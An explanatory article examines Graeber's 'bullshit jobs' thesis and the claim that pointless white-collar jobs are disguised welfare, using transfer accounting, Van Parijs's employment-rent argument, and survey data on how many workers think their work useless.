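# Bullshit jobs and make-work as hidden welfare for white-collar workers

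## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some office jobs produce very little but pay a full salary. A few writers have suggested that such a salary is a form of welfare. It supports a household, as a benefit payment would, but it comes through an employer's payroll and everyone involved calls it pay. The suggestion grew out of a debate about useless work that the American anthropologist David Graeber opened in his magazine essay *On the Phenomenon of Bullshit Jobs* (2013) and continued in his book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018).

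White-collar work is professional, managerial, administrative, clerical and similar office work. Make-work is work that somebody creates or keeps mainly to employ a person, rather than for what it produces. Governments have sometimes done this openly. Graeber cites the Works Progress Administration, which the United States set up during the Great Depression, and the full-employment policies of the Soviet Union and Communist China. Make-work is defined by the payer's motive, so it can still produce something useful, such as a good road, whereas Graeber defines a bullshit job by what the worker thinks of the work. People who make the hidden-welfare claim combine these ideas and believe that much white-collar work is make-work that nobody admits to.

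### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The usual starting point is a forecast by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a slump, he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, as long as there were no important wars and no important increase in population. An eightfold rise needs growth of only about 2.1 per cent a year. He also described a side effect, "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would pass.

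Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week to help people adjust to leisure, not as an estimate of how much work would remain. He thought people had trained themselves to strive for so long that everybody would need some work to be content, so society should share out whatever work was left. He expected that working about three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week, would put off the problem for a long time. Some of the work in Keynes's future would therefore exist partly for the worker's sake, though he assumed hardly anyone would still be working out of economic need.

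Graeber asked why the fifteen-hour week that Keynes forecast had not arrived. He gave its expected date as the end of the twentieth century, about thirty years too early, but his question does not depend on the date. Technology had advanced much as Keynes expected, yet most people still worked full weeks. Graeber rejected the standard explanation, that people had chosen more goods over more free time, because few of the new jobs involved making or distributing those goods. The growth was in administration, finance, corporate law, human resources and public relations. "It's as if someone were out there making up pointless jobs," he wrote, to keep everyone working.

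Other explanations have been offered for why the short working week Keynes predicted never arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Emma Duncan, who reviewed Graeber's book for *The Times*, thought the premise was shaky because the average British week had fallen from 56 hours in 1900 to 31 in 2018. Keynes had also assumed there would be no major war or large rise in population, and both followed. The failure of his prediction is a reason to look for pointless jobs, but it is weak evidence that they exist.

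### What counts as a bullshit job

Graeber refined his definition by testing it on awkward cases. He first defined a bullshit job as one "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious that even the employee cannot justify its existence". A Mafia hit man does more harm than good, but it seemed wrong to Graeber to call his a bullshit job, partly because the hit man makes little pretence of doing good. Graeber therefore added that the employee must feel obliged to pretend the job has a point. Nobody pays a hit man a regular wage for killing people either, so Graeber limited the term to paid employment and made the pretence a condition of that employment.

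Graeber's definition relies on the worker's own judgment. He assumes that this judgment is generally correct, because nobody has found an adequate way to measure social value and the person doing the work sees it most closely. He allows for exceptions, such as banks that split up tasks so that staff cannot see what they contribute. The welfare claim depends heavily on this assumption because it is about what the jobs produce, not only how workers feel about them. A senior lobbyist who sincerely believes in lobbying does not have a bullshit job by Graeber's definition, even if the work is worthless to everyone else.

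A bullshit job is also different from a bad one. Graeber calls useful but badly paid work "shit jobs", and gives the example of the cleaners at his own university. An outside agency employed them, paid them little and had them work with chemicals that often damaged their hands. But the buildings needed cleaning, and the cleaners knew it. Bullshit jobs tend to be salaried, respectable and comfortable, and the people in them suspect that nothing would change if they stopped working. This contrast is essential to the welfare claim, which holds that other people subsidise the office worker. If a cleaner is paid less than her work is worth, she is the one subsidising other people.

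### The five types

Graeber sorted pointless jobs into five types, using 124 accounts from online discussions of his essay and more than 250 testimonies he solicited in 2016.

*Flunkies* exist mainly to make somebody else look or feel important. Gerte, a receptionist at a Dutch publishing company, answered about one call a day, kept a dish full of mints and wound a grandfather clock once a week.

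*Goons* do somewhat aggressive work, and employers need them only because other employers have them. Lobbyists, telemarketers and corporate lawyers are the standard examples. Graeber also asks, though he admits to being slightly facetious, why Oxford needs a dozen or more public relations staff to persuade the public that it is a good university.

*Duct tapers* deal with the effects of a fault that the organisation could fix instead. When the shelves in Graeber's office collapsed and the carpenter didn't return, Graeber found that the university employed a man whose entire job seemed to be apologising for the carpenter's absence, when it could have spent the money on a second carpenter.

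*Box tickers* let an organisation claim to be doing something that it is not doing. Betsy, for example, interviewed care-home residents about their preferred leisure activities and filled in forms with their answers. She logged the forms on a computer, where everyone forgot about them, and the work took up time she could have spent entertaining the residents.

*Taskmasters* supervise people who do not need it, or invent pointless tasks for them. Ben, a middle manager, assigned work to ten people who he thought could have managed without him. He estimated that he spent at least 75 per cent of his time allocating and checking work.

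These cases make it hard to doubt that such jobs exist. They don't show how common the jobs are, because the people who wrote in had already decided that their work was pointless, and Graeber says the material would not support most kinds of statistical analysis. Some of the five types also don't fit the idea of a salary as a gift. A good lobbyist makes money for the firm that hires him, and any loss falls on people outside it. Even Gerte's job was useful to her employer because, as Graeber concedes, authors and contractors might not take a publisher seriously if nobody sat at its front desk.

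### Dummy jobs and hidden unemployment

The book comes closest to the welfare claim in its argument about automation. Since the 1930s people have warned that machines would cause mass unemployment, but official unemployment in rich countries has mostly stayed between 3 and 8 per cent. Graeber rejects the usual conclusion that the warnings were wrong. He argues that automation did destroy the need for most people's labour, and that societies "stopped the gap by adding dummy jobs". If we exclude the pointless jobs and the real jobs that exist only to support them, he says, 50 to 60 per cent of the population has in effect been thrown out of work.

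The number is much less certain than the idea. Most of it comes from polls in which 37 to 40 per cent of workers saw little or no point in their jobs. The rest has to come from support jobs, which those polls did not measure.

Graeber bases the idea on changes in the make-up of the workforce. Economists tend to class all work outside farming and manufacturing as "services", which makes it sound as if most people have jobs like waiting tables. In 1992 the library scientist Robert Taylor separated information work from other services. Waiters, barbers, sales clerks and similar staff had stayed at roughly 20 per cent of American workers for more than a century, and the growth in services had come from administrators, consultants, clerical workers, accountants and IT staff. Taylor's category also includes scientists, teachers and librarians, as Graeber notes, so its growth cannot by itself show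 that pointless work has grown.

The main question is whether the new office jobs are new uses for labour, in Keynes's sense, or only new job titles. *The Economist* answered the 2013 essay within two days. Its writer argued that modern production is enormously complicated, and that shuffling papers is the clerical version of assembly-line work, which is dull and remote from the final product but necessary. Graeber replied with the case of American universities, where the number of administrative support staff rose by 240 per cent between 1985 and 2005 while student enrolment rose by 56 per cent. He saw no sign that teaching had become several times more complicated. This is a good answer for universities, but it doesn't settle whether a car manufacturer with suppliers in thirty countries needs its new office jobs.

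### Control or support

If dummy jobs do fill the gap, we still need to explain why anyone would pay for them. In 2013 Graeber argued that the jobs keep people under control. He wrote that the ruling class had worked out that a happy population with free time was "a mortal danger" to it, and that the belief that work is good in itself was very convenient for it. He is more careful in the book, where he says that nobody designed the system and that managers create pointless posts for their own reasons. The main one is what he calls managerial feudalism, in which large organisations share out their income by giving managers subordinates they do not need. His political question is why nobody with power stepped in to stop it.

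On the welfare reading, the jobs survive because people need the money. Graeber's own material offers a good deal of support for this. Alphonso, who managed five translators in Ireland, adjusted his reports to head office in Japan so that the team would look busy and nobody would lose their job. Rufus got a job handling complaints at a biomedical company where his father was a vice president, and spent most of his time there playing Minesweeper. Graeber wonders why the father did not simply give him an allowance. Barack Obama told an interviewer that the paperwork a single-payer health system would save represented one, two or three million jobs at insurers and elsewhere, and asked where those people would find work. Graeber sees this as a possible "smoking gun", but it seems weaker than that, since a politician may fear sudden mass layoffs without thinking the work useless.

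The two readings, control and support, can overlap. Graeber imagines a feudal lord with far more grain than his household can eat. Destitute people gather around his mansion for the food, and they may become dangerous if he drives them off. So he puts them in uniform and gives them minor tasks, which lets him feed them and keep an eye on them. But the readings imply different things about an office. If the purpose is control, we would expect managers to care about the hours and about people looking busy even when there is nothing to do, as did the supervisors of Brendan, a student who worked in a college dining hall. If the purpose is support, the pay is what matters and the empty hours are a waste. Brendan took this view: there was "no reason not to just give students the money".

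Few people have argued outright that pointless jobs are welfare. Nathan Heller made the clearest statement of the idea in his 2018 review of Graeber's book in *The New Yorker*. He proposed that some of these jobs are a kind of workfare (welfare that recipients must work for), which lets people who could not otherwise find employment appear to support themselves. This describes a store greeter better than a brand manager, so the white-collar version of the claim goes further than Heller did. *Bullshit Jobs and Parkinson's Law* (2026), a blog post, attributes to Graeber the view that these roles grow out of a social need to keep white-collar workers busy, which concerns their time more than their income. Graeber came closest to the welfare claim in an interview with Wisconsin Public Radio. He complained of a system in which "you don't get any money unless you work" and said that society could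 just give people the money, meaning a universal basic income, but he did not go on to say that salaries for pointless jobs already serve that purpose.

### What has to be true

The full argument, as its supporters now make it, requires five separate claims to be true. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

1. **The jobs exist in number.** A few hundred volunteers with good stories are not enough.
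2. **They pay more than they produce.** A worker's sense of futility is a clue to this, but a dull or distant task can still be worth its wage.
3. **They survive because of the income they provide.** If a publisher keeps a receptionist in order to look respectable, her salary supports her, but that is not why the post exists.
4. **The income goes mainly to white-collar workers.** Graeber thought it did. In an interview, *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism*, he placed such jobs mostly in "clerical, administrative, managerial, and supervisory roles".
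5. **AI will increase them.** On Graeber's history, machines took over useful work and societies made up pointless office work to replace it. AI can do much of the office work too, so the same pressure could produce more dummy jobs or wipe out the ones that exist.

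## When a salary is partly a transfer

A job can be a bad deal for the employer, a good one for the worker, and make no difference to anyone else. So before we say that a job pays more than it produces, we have to specify whose gains and losses we are counting. Four terms distinguish these calculations.

The *private value* of a job is what the work is worth to the employer, which for a company is the revenue it brings in or the costs it saves. This can be hard to see from outside, as with Gerte at her publisher's front desk. The *social value* of a job is what the work is worth to everyone, counting gains and losses to people outside the firm. A *transfer* is income that a person receives without producing equal value for whoever pays. *Job rent* is how much better off a job leaves a worker than the next-best option would.

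The sums are short:

- The employer's transfer is the salary minus the private value of the job.
- The worker's gain, or job rent, is the salary minus the pay in the next-best job.
- Society's loss is what the worker would have produced in the next-best job minus the social value of this one.

The last sum does not include the salary because paying it moves money from one person to another without making society poorer overall. Society loses only if the worker could have done something more valuable with the time.

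### A worked example

Suppose a company pays a coordinator $90,000 a year to write reports. The reports save the company $30,000 and affect nobody outside it, so their private and social values are both $30,000. Her next-best job, at another company, would pay $55,000 and produce $60,000 worth of value.

Suppose a worker earns 90,000 dollars for work worth 30,000, and could earn 55,000 at another firm for work worth 60,000. Her employer gives away 60,000 dollars, she gains 35,000, and the other firm misses out on 5,000 in profit. Together these come to a loss of 30,000 dollars for society, which is the difference between what she produces and what she could have produced at the other firm.

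This is an expensive way to support the coordinator. The company gives away 60,000 dollars to make her 35,000 dollars better off, so she gains about 58 cents for each dollar it gives away. The other 25,000 dollars only helps replace a wage she could have earned elsewhere.

The example leaves out taxes and assumes that the two jobs are equally pleasant. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers on how large a guaranteed income they would accept in place of their work. Among those who valued work mainly for its own sake, 23 per cent would have refused even 120 per cent of their wage, as would 17 per cent of those who valued it mainly for status. To these people a job is worth more than the money. If the coordinator would have enjoyed the other job and finds the reports demoralizing, her real gain is less than 35,000 dollars.

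### A well-paid job can still be worth its wage

A large job rent, meaning pay well above what a worker could get elsewhere, does not mean that the employer is giving money away. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which some tasks pay such rents. Each group of workers has a base wage, which is multiplied by a factor of one or more to give the wage for each task. A factor above one may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or firms that pay extra to get more effort. Extra pay for rare skills or unpleasant conditions does not count as rent.

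Firms in this model hire for a task until the last worker adds as much value as the wage, so a high-rent job is worth its high wage to the firm. The last worker hired into such a job also produces more there than they would elsewhere, so the economy has too few of these jobs.

If the coordinator's reports were instead worth 90,000 dollars to the company and to society, she would still gain 35,000 dollars. But her employer would give away nothing, and society would be 30,000 dollars better off than if she had taken the other job. Her job rent is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a worker's job rent whether the job is make-work.

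Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that American workers displaced by automation between 1980 and 2016 had been earning about 35 per cent more than their opportunity cost, meaning what their labour could earn elsewhere. By their estimate, cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of these jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. Firms had automated some tasks because the wages were high, even though the workers had nothing better to move to. So an employer that replaces an expensive worker has not necessarily eliminated waste.

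### When there is no other job

Now suppose the coordinator's next-best job disappears and nothing replaces it, so she would be at home if she left her post. Keeping her at her desk then means society gives up her free time, including any cooking, repairs or childcare she would have done, rather than the output of another job.

Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-work Time*, offered job applicants random combinations of wages and hours and used their choices to estimate what their time was worth to them. For unemployed applicants, the leisure and household work they would lose by taking a full-time job was worth 60 per cent of their after-tax marginal product, which is roughly what they would add to output. Including childcare and the fixed costs of having a job, such as travel, raised the figure to 72 per cent.

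If we apply the 60 per cent to the 60,000 dollars that the coordinator could once have produced elsewhere, and again ignore taxes, her free time is worth 36,000 dollars. Her employer still gives away 60,000. She now gains 54,000, because without the job she would have free time but no pay. Society loses only 6,000, the difference in value between her free time and her reports. At 72 per cent the loss would be 13,200. If she valued her free time at less than 30,000 dollars, society would be better off with her in the job. That is quite possible, since many people find unemployment miserable and earn less for years after it.

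This is why displacement by AI matters to the welfare argument. If AI eliminates the coordinator's alternatives, her pointless post costs society much less, although the post itself hasn't changed. It also becomes a more efficient way to support her, because 90 cents of each dollar the company gives away now reaches her. She also loses more if the company abolishes the post.

The coordinator might find other work if she lost her post. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, automation pushed the groups it affected towards lower-paid jobs. If her next-best job both paid and produced 40,000 dollars, staying in her present post would leave her 50,000 dollars better off and society 10,000 dollars worse off.

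AI may also be able to write the coordinator's reports. If software could do it for 2,000 dollars a year, her work would save the company 2,000 dollars instead of 30,000, because the company could replace her for that amount. The company would then be giving away 88,000 dollars. If she had no other job available, society would lose 34,000 dollars, which is more than in the original example. So AI reduces society's loss from a pointless job when it eliminates the worker's alternatives, but increases that loss when it can do the job itself. People who make the welfare argument tend to mention only the first effect.

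### Who pays

The coordinator is only one kind of worker who might call a job pointless. Two others are easy to confuse with her.

One is a lobbyist who wins contracts worth 150,000 dollars in profit to his employer. A rival firm would have done the work equally well and made the same profit, so he has added nothing overall. The other is a technician who tests a bank's backup systems. The systems have never failed, and she is convinced that nobody would notice if she stopped. In fact, the tests save the bank an average of 95,000 dollars a year in losses that would otherwise occur. Let each of them earn 90,000 dollars and have the same next-best job as the coordinator had at the start. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

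| | Coordinator: employer loses | Lobbyist: employer gains, society does not | Technician: useful, feels useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 30 | 150 | 95 |
| Social value | 30 | 0 | 95 |
| Employer | −60 | +60 | +5 |
| Worker | +35 | +35 | +35 |
| Next-best employer | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rival firm | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Society | −30 | −60 | +35 |

The coordinator's salary is plainly disguised welfare. In a company, the owners pay for it unless the company can pass the cost on to customers through higher prices or to other staff through smaller raises. In a government office, taxpayers pay for it, and politicians may have reasons to prefer this to a cash benefit. The salary of Rufus, the vice president's son, was also disguised welfare. The company's owners paid it, whereas his father would have had to pay an allowance himself. An employer can also lose money on a post by mistake, and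 the salary then supports the worker just as well, but probably only until somebody notices.

The lobbyist does more damage than the coordinator, but his salary is not welfare, because his employer would lose money by dismissing him. The loss from his work falls on the rival firm's owners, who had no say in hiring him. His work is zero-sum, meaning that it wins income for one side mostly by taking it from another. A company can have reason to employ him even if it has no interest in looking after anybody. Showing that lobbying is useless to society therefore does not show that lobbyists are on welfare.

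Nobody subsidises the technician, because the bank makes a small profit on her. If anyone is worse off, it is the technician, who spends her days believing that her work is worthless. By Graeber's definition, she may well have a bullshit job. If researchers asked all three workers whether their work was useful, she and the coordinator might say no, while the lobbyist might say yes. Using those answers to identify salaries that are partly transfers would wrongly include the technician's and miss the lobbyist's.

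### Jobs as scarce assets

In all three cases the worker gets 35,000 dollars more than somebody with the same skills in the 55,000-dollar job. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that this is a matter of justice even when the work is useful, in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), an essay that Widerquist (2013) included in the anthology *Basic Income*.

Van Parijs defines real freedom as having the means to pursue whatever life one wants, and he thinks a just society gives as much of it as possible to those who have least. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy and Lazy, who own equal plots of land. Crazy wants to work hard, earn a lot and have more land. Lazy would give up his plot for some of what Crazy grows on it. The fair arrangement is for Crazy to pay Lazy the market value of the plot, which Lazy can live on without working. Across a whole society, everyone would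 receive an equal share of the value of its external resources, paid for by those who use them.

But an income based on wealth alone would be small, since inheritances and gifts came to only about 10 to 15 per cent of national income by Van Parijs's estimate. He therefore adds jobs to the pool. Wages often don't fall until everyone who wants a given job can have it, as they would in a textbook labour market. Workers who already have jobs can hold out for more because it is costly to replace them, and firms may pay extra so that staff have something to lose if they slack. As a result, one person can have a well-paid job while another with equal wealth and skills can't get one. Van Parijs concludes that "the holding of a job constitutes a third type of resource", alongside wealth and skills.

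Van Parijs argues that scarce jobs should be shared like scarce land. Everyone would get a tradable right to an equal share of the jobs, and those who wanted more would buy it from the others. Nobody can run an auction for every type of job, so he proposes taxing wages and paying out the proceeds as a basic income. The tax targets what he calls employment rent, the gap between what people get from their jobs and the lower income they would need if the market cleared. He thinks these rents can be huge even at full employment, because many people in bad jobs would gladly do better ones at the going wage. He includes himself and most of his readers among those who "appropriate a huge employment rent".

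Van Parijs's argument differs from the claim that some jobs are pointless. The professor in his example may be worth the full salary to the university. Part of that salary is unearned because such posts are scarce, even if the employer gives nothing away. His view still supports the broader idea that a respectable salary can include a gift. In a 2009 lecture, he compared office work to attending an aunt's boring tea parties to stay in her will. You had to turn up, but that does not mean you deserve the whole inheritance.

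The political theorist Robert van der Veen accepts the comparison but uses it to argue against the conclusion. His *Why auntie's boring tea parties matter for the fair distribution of gifts* points out that people would bid less for an inheritance that came with tea parties. He imagines an auction in which three people have equal numbers of tokens. One buys an inheritance of 10,000 euros with no conditions. For the same tokens, another can buy 15,000 euros' worth of inheritance with tea parties attached, and the third can buy 35,000 euros' worth of part-time work. The first person could have had more money but decided it was not worth the tea parties or the work. The additional 5,000 and 25,000 euros are therefore a reward for effort, and the first person has no complaint about them.

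In this example the three receive 20,000 euros each on average, and half of that is a reward for effort. Van der Veen argues that if a tax collects 10,000 euros per person, the state should give out 5,000 unconditionally and offer the other 5,000 in return for similar work. This might still allow a basic income, but a smaller one than Van Parijs wants.

Van Parijs has answered a later version of the objection, by van der Veen and Loek Groot. In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) agree that the state could share out the money in return for work, but say it could also do so according to how often people pray or hop on one foot. They argue that any such condition favours one idea of a good life over others, and that people who work will earn money on top of their basic income anyway. This is a good reply to someone who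 simply thinks that work is virtuous. It seems weaker against the auction, where the reward for effort comes from the bidders' own choices, not from a state decision that work is better than prayer.

Van der Veen's defence of the worker fits a useful job better than a pointless one. He argues partly that people who pay tax on their salaries first had to do something of value to others, and the coordinator produced only 30,000 dollars of such value. But if the reports are tedious enough, she would need some of her 90,000 dollars to put up with them, and that part of her salary is neither payment for output nor a gift.

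## How many workers think their work is useless

Nearly all the numbers in the debate about useless jobs come from surveys that ask workers about their own work. The share of British workers who said their job was useless or made no real contribution ranges from about 5 to 37 per cent across these surveys. Most of that gap comes from how the question was worded, and some from which answers the researchers counted.

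### A contribution to the world

Graeber's main figure comes from a YouGov poll published in August 2015. Earlier that year, somebody had put up signs on the London Underground quoting his essay, and YouGov wanted to know how many people agreed. It asked British workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said yes, 37 per cent said no and 13 per cent were unsure. The sample was fairly small, at just over 900 workers according to Workplace Insight's *A third of British workers believe their jobs have no meaning*.

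The poll asked whether workers' jobs made a meaningful contribution to the world, which is a lot to expect. A hairdresser can be certain that her customers want their hair cut and still answer no. Many people seem to have taken the question this way, because 63 per cent of workers called their job personally fulfilling. Of those who answered no, 53 per cent said they were unlikely to change jobs in the next year.

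YouGov repeated the question in 2024 with a larger sample of 5,889 workers, which made it possible to compare industries, and 33 per cent said no. The share was 53 per cent in both retail and financial services and 50 per cent in hospitality, compared with 16 per cent in education and 13 per cent in health. The finance result fits Graeber's theory well, but he regarded shop and restaurant work as useful, and shop staff were just as likely to say no. Many of them probably meant that their work was small in scale, not that nobody needed it.

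The result also varies by country. When YouGov polled American workers in 2015, only 24 per cent said their job made no meaningful contribution. That sample was even smaller, at 480 people, according to Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless*. Graeber's other source was a poll by a Dutch human resources firm, Schouten & Nelissen, in which 40 per cent of workers did not find their job meaningful. The sociologists Soffia, Wood and Burchell looked for details of the firm's methods for *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2021) and found very little.

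### Useful to society

*Socially Useless Jobs*, by the economists Dur and van Lent, uses a much larger source, the International Social Survey Programme. The data cover more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries, interviewed in 1989, 1997, 2005 and 2015. Each worker said how far they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". The paper counts a job as socially useless if the worker disagreed or strongly disagreed.

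In 2015, when the survey covered about 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 8 per cent considered their job useless in this sense. Nearly 75 per cent considered it useful, and the other 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The share who considered their job useless had been 6 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in 1997 and 6 per cent in 2005, and it tended to be higher in recessions than in booms. Dur and van Lent found no upward trend, although Graeber wrote that the share of jobs whose holders think them pointless "has been increasing rapidly in recent years".

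In business, 11 per cent of workers thought their jobs useless, compared with 3 per cent in the public sector. Almost no teachers, health workers or firefighters thought so, but the share among government clerks was close to the overall average. Managers were no more likely than other staff to think their jobs useless. The twenty occupations with the highest shares included economists. They also included marketing and public relations professionals, finance managers and sales agents, all above 14 per cent, and assemblers, machine operators and labourers, all close to 14 per cent. Dur and van Lent suggest that some of the marketing, finance and sales workers doubt whether their work does any good, while the factory workers do such a small part of a larger task that they lose sight of its purpose.

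Useless jobs don't seem to pay extra. Economists would expect a job with an unpleasant feature to pay more than a similar job without it, since otherwise people would choose the other one. Dur and van Lent looked for this effect through job satisfaction, measured on a seven-point scale. Workers who cared about being useful and thought their job was useless scored 0.52 points lower than similar workers in useful jobs. If higher pay had made up for part of the loss, the gap should have widened when Dur and van Lent compared people on the same wage, but it stayed at 0.52. Even without extra pay, a worker who earns an ordinary wage and produces nothing is receiving a transfer.

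Dur and van Lent also tested three possible causes:

- **Bad management.** They compared the average quality of management in manufacturing with the share of manufacturing workers who thought their jobs useless, in fourteen countries. They found no relation.
- **Job protection.** Strict dismissal laws could force employers to keep people who have nothing left to do. Across 31 countries, the strictness of these laws had no relation to the share of useless jobs.
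- **Labour hoarding**, which means keeping staff through a slump although there is too little for them to do. In 27 countries, the share of useless jobs was about half a percentage point higher when the economy was weaker by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. This result is only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

The job protection result counts against one version of the welfare argument, in which the law makes employers provide income support. But a comparison of only fourteen countries can detect only a strong effect, and an employee whom the law protects from dismissal may still believe the job is useful. Dur and van Lent say they cannot draw firm conclusions from correlations.

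### The feeling of doing useful work

The lowest figures come from the European Working Conditions Survey, which the European Union's agency for research on working life, Eurofound, runs every few years. Interviewers ask people how often they "have the feeling of doing useful work", on a five-point scale from always to never. Soffia and colleagues counted a job as useless if the worker answered rarely or never. They left out the self-employed and looked at the 28 countries then in the EU:

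| Year | Employees in the sample | Rarely or never feel useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 21,536 | 7.2% |
| 2010 | 29,716 | 5.5% |
| 2015 | 29,784 | 4.8% |

The share of workers who thought their work was useless also fell in Britain and similar economies, which Graeber might mainly have had in mind. In the United Kingdom and Ireland it went from 8.7 per cent in 2005 to 5.6 per cent in 2015. Among British workers under 30, 7.2 per cent of graduates thought their work was useless, compared with 14.6 per cent of non-graduates, although Graeber argued that student debt pushes young graduates into pointless jobs.

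Two surveys from 2024 give similar results. The British Skills and Employment Survey included the same question for the first time, so it can't show a trend. *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, by Zhou, Davies and colleagues, reports that 5 per cent of its 5,465 respondents rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, including 1 per cent who never did. Three-quarters felt it always or most of the time. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, which covered 36,644 workers in 35 countries, 85 per cent felt useful always or most of the time. The remaining 15 per cent can't be compared directly with the 4.8 per cent for 2015, because it includes everyone who answered "sometimes". The share who rarely or never felt useful is therefore at most 15 per cent, and probably much lower.

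### Why the figures differ

The British results show the effect of wording most clearly, because the workforce was nearly the same each time.

| Question to workers in Britain | Year | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your job make a meaningful contribution to the world? | 2015 | No | 37% |
| The same question | 2024 | No | 33% |
| "My job is useful to society" | 2015 | Disagree | 10% |
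| How often do you have the feeling of doing useful work? | 2015 | Rarely or never | 5.6% (with Ireland) |
| The same question | 2023–24 | Rarely or never | 5% |

The questions differ in who the work is supposed to benefit. Work can be useful to an employer or a customer without being useful to society, and useful to society without contributing much to the world. The possible answers differ too. YouGov's respondents could answer yes, no or unsure, whereas the working conditions surveys count people who only sometimes feel useful as having useful jobs. In the 2024 British survey, this middle group was about 20 per cent of workers. Adding them to those who answered rarely or never would raise the share counted as having useless jobs from 5 to about 25 per cent.

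Graeber defines a bullshit job as one that even the worker cannot justify. Someone who sometimes does useful work can justify the job at least in part, so "rarely or never" is closer to his meaning than YouGov's "no". But his definition also includes harmful work, and an employee who serves a harmful company well may feel useful every day. The question about society is better at picking up these people. The best estimate therefore seems to be that about 5 to 10 per cent of workers, or millions of people in Europe alone, think their jobs are useless in roughly Graeber's sense.

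### Office workers or labourers

The hidden-welfare claim is about office workers. Even the 2015 YouGov poll doesn't support Graeber's view that most people in information jobs thought the world would hardly notice if their jobs disappeared. Soffia and colleagues point out that manual workers in that poll were more likely than office workers to say their job made no contribution. The average was 37 per cent, so the share among office workers must have been lower.

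European data show the same pattern. In 2015 the share of workers who rarely or never felt useful was highest among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport (15.2 per cent) and assemblers (11.8 per cent). It was 9.7 per cent among refuse workers and 8.1 per cent among cleaners, whose jobs Graeber considered plainly useful, compared with 2.8 per cent among general clerks and 1.9 per cent among business and administration professionals. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerical workers made up about half of all employees in the sample but less than a third of those who rarely or never felt useful. Even without teachers and health workers, who rarely doubt their usefulness, the share in these groups would be under 4 per cent.

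American data give a different picture. Walo (2023), in *'Bullshit' After All?*, used a 2015 survey of 1,811 workers in 21 occupational groups. Besides the question about useful work, the survey asked how often people's work gave them a feeling of "making a positive impact on community and society". Nineteen per cent answered rarely or never. Walo then compared workers with similar levels of routine, autonomy and management quality. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, people in business and finance and in sales were more than twice as likely as others to see their jobs as socially useless. The British Sociological Association, whose journal published the study, gives ratios of 1.9 for managers and 1.6 for office assistants. Walo found a significant effect for all of Graeber's suspect occupations except law.

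Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. A saleswoman who meets her targets has good reason to feel useful to her employer, but she may doubt that her community gains anything. She can answer yes to the European question, while the American survey also asked about community and society. Dur gives this explanation in the journalist Shayla Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?*, suggesting that Walo's study may have set a higher standard for usefulness. His own results fit this quite well. His question mentioned society, and marketing staff and assemblers were both near the top of his list of workers who thought their jobs were useless.

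The other part comes from the adjustments. Office workers usually have more interesting tasks and more freedom than labourers, and both make people feel more useful. Suppose that 2 per cent of workers feel useless whatever their job, that bad working conditions add 8 points, and that something about the purpose of office work adds 3. If only the labourers have bad conditions, 10 per cent of them will feel useless, compared with 5 per cent of office workers. If both groups had good conditions, the order would reverse, with 5 per cent of office workers and 2 per cent of labourers feeling useless. Soffia and colleagues reported shares like the first pair, while Walo estimated something like the second.

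Walo's method is the right one for testing whether something about finance or sales, apart from working conditions, makes people doubt their work. But the welfare claim also depends on who holds the useless jobs, and for that the unadjusted shares matter more. The American sample is also small, with fewer than 90 people per occupational group on average. Because the two studies differ in their questions, adjustments and countries, we can't tell how much of their disagreement each difference explains. They do agree about sales workers, 7.7 per cent of whom felt their work was useless in the European data, well above the average.

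Finance shows most clearly how much the results depend on the question. More than half of British finance workers told YouGov in 2024 that they made no meaningful contribution to the world. *Identification with work*, published by the German statistical office Destatis, reports that 93 per cent of finance workers in a 2021 telephone survey always or often felt their work was useful, the same share as in education.

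### Useless jobs or bad bosses

If labourers and refuse workers are among the most likely to feel their work is useless, the feeling must often have some cause other than useless work. Soffia and colleagues propose alienation, an idea from Karl Marx. In their version, people come to feel their work is useless when they can't use and develop their abilities in it, or when others at work don't recognise those abilities, even if the work is valuable.

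To test this, they compared nearly 60 features of people's jobs with how useful people felt. Feeling useful correlated most strongly with having a boss who respects you as a person and with being able to apply your own ideas, both at about 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Having enough time to do the job came next among the conditions of the work itself, at 0.29. These correlations are moderate, but most other features had much weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain in 2024. Among workers with strong support from managers, 44 per cent always felt they were doing useful work, compared with 19 per cent of those with little support. Pay made little difference. The best-paid third were slightly less likely than the worst-paid third to feel useful all the time, at 28 against 34 per cent.

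Dur and van Lent found no link between useless jobs and bad management. Soffia and colleagues think this is because a national average is a poor guide to any particular boss, which seems right. But the causation behind their own correlations could also run the other way. If nothing depends on an employee's work, a manager has little reason to comment on it, ask for ideas or consult the employee before setting objectives. The job would then show the signs of alienation because it was useless to begin with. Each survey questioned its workers only once, so it can't separate the two explanations. Walo found that alienation and occupation both matter, and he told Love that a job may feel useless because it is, because the conditions are bad, or for both reasons.

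The alienation argument also weakens the evidence that useless jobs are rare. Soffia and colleagues use workers' answers to show that few jobs are useless, and then argue that these answers are a poor guide to what a job is worth. If labourers can misjudge their work, so can consultants who think theirs is useful. The 4.8 per cent figure is a fair reply to Graeber, who relied on workers to judge their own jobs, but it doesn't show that the other 95 per cent of jobs are useful.

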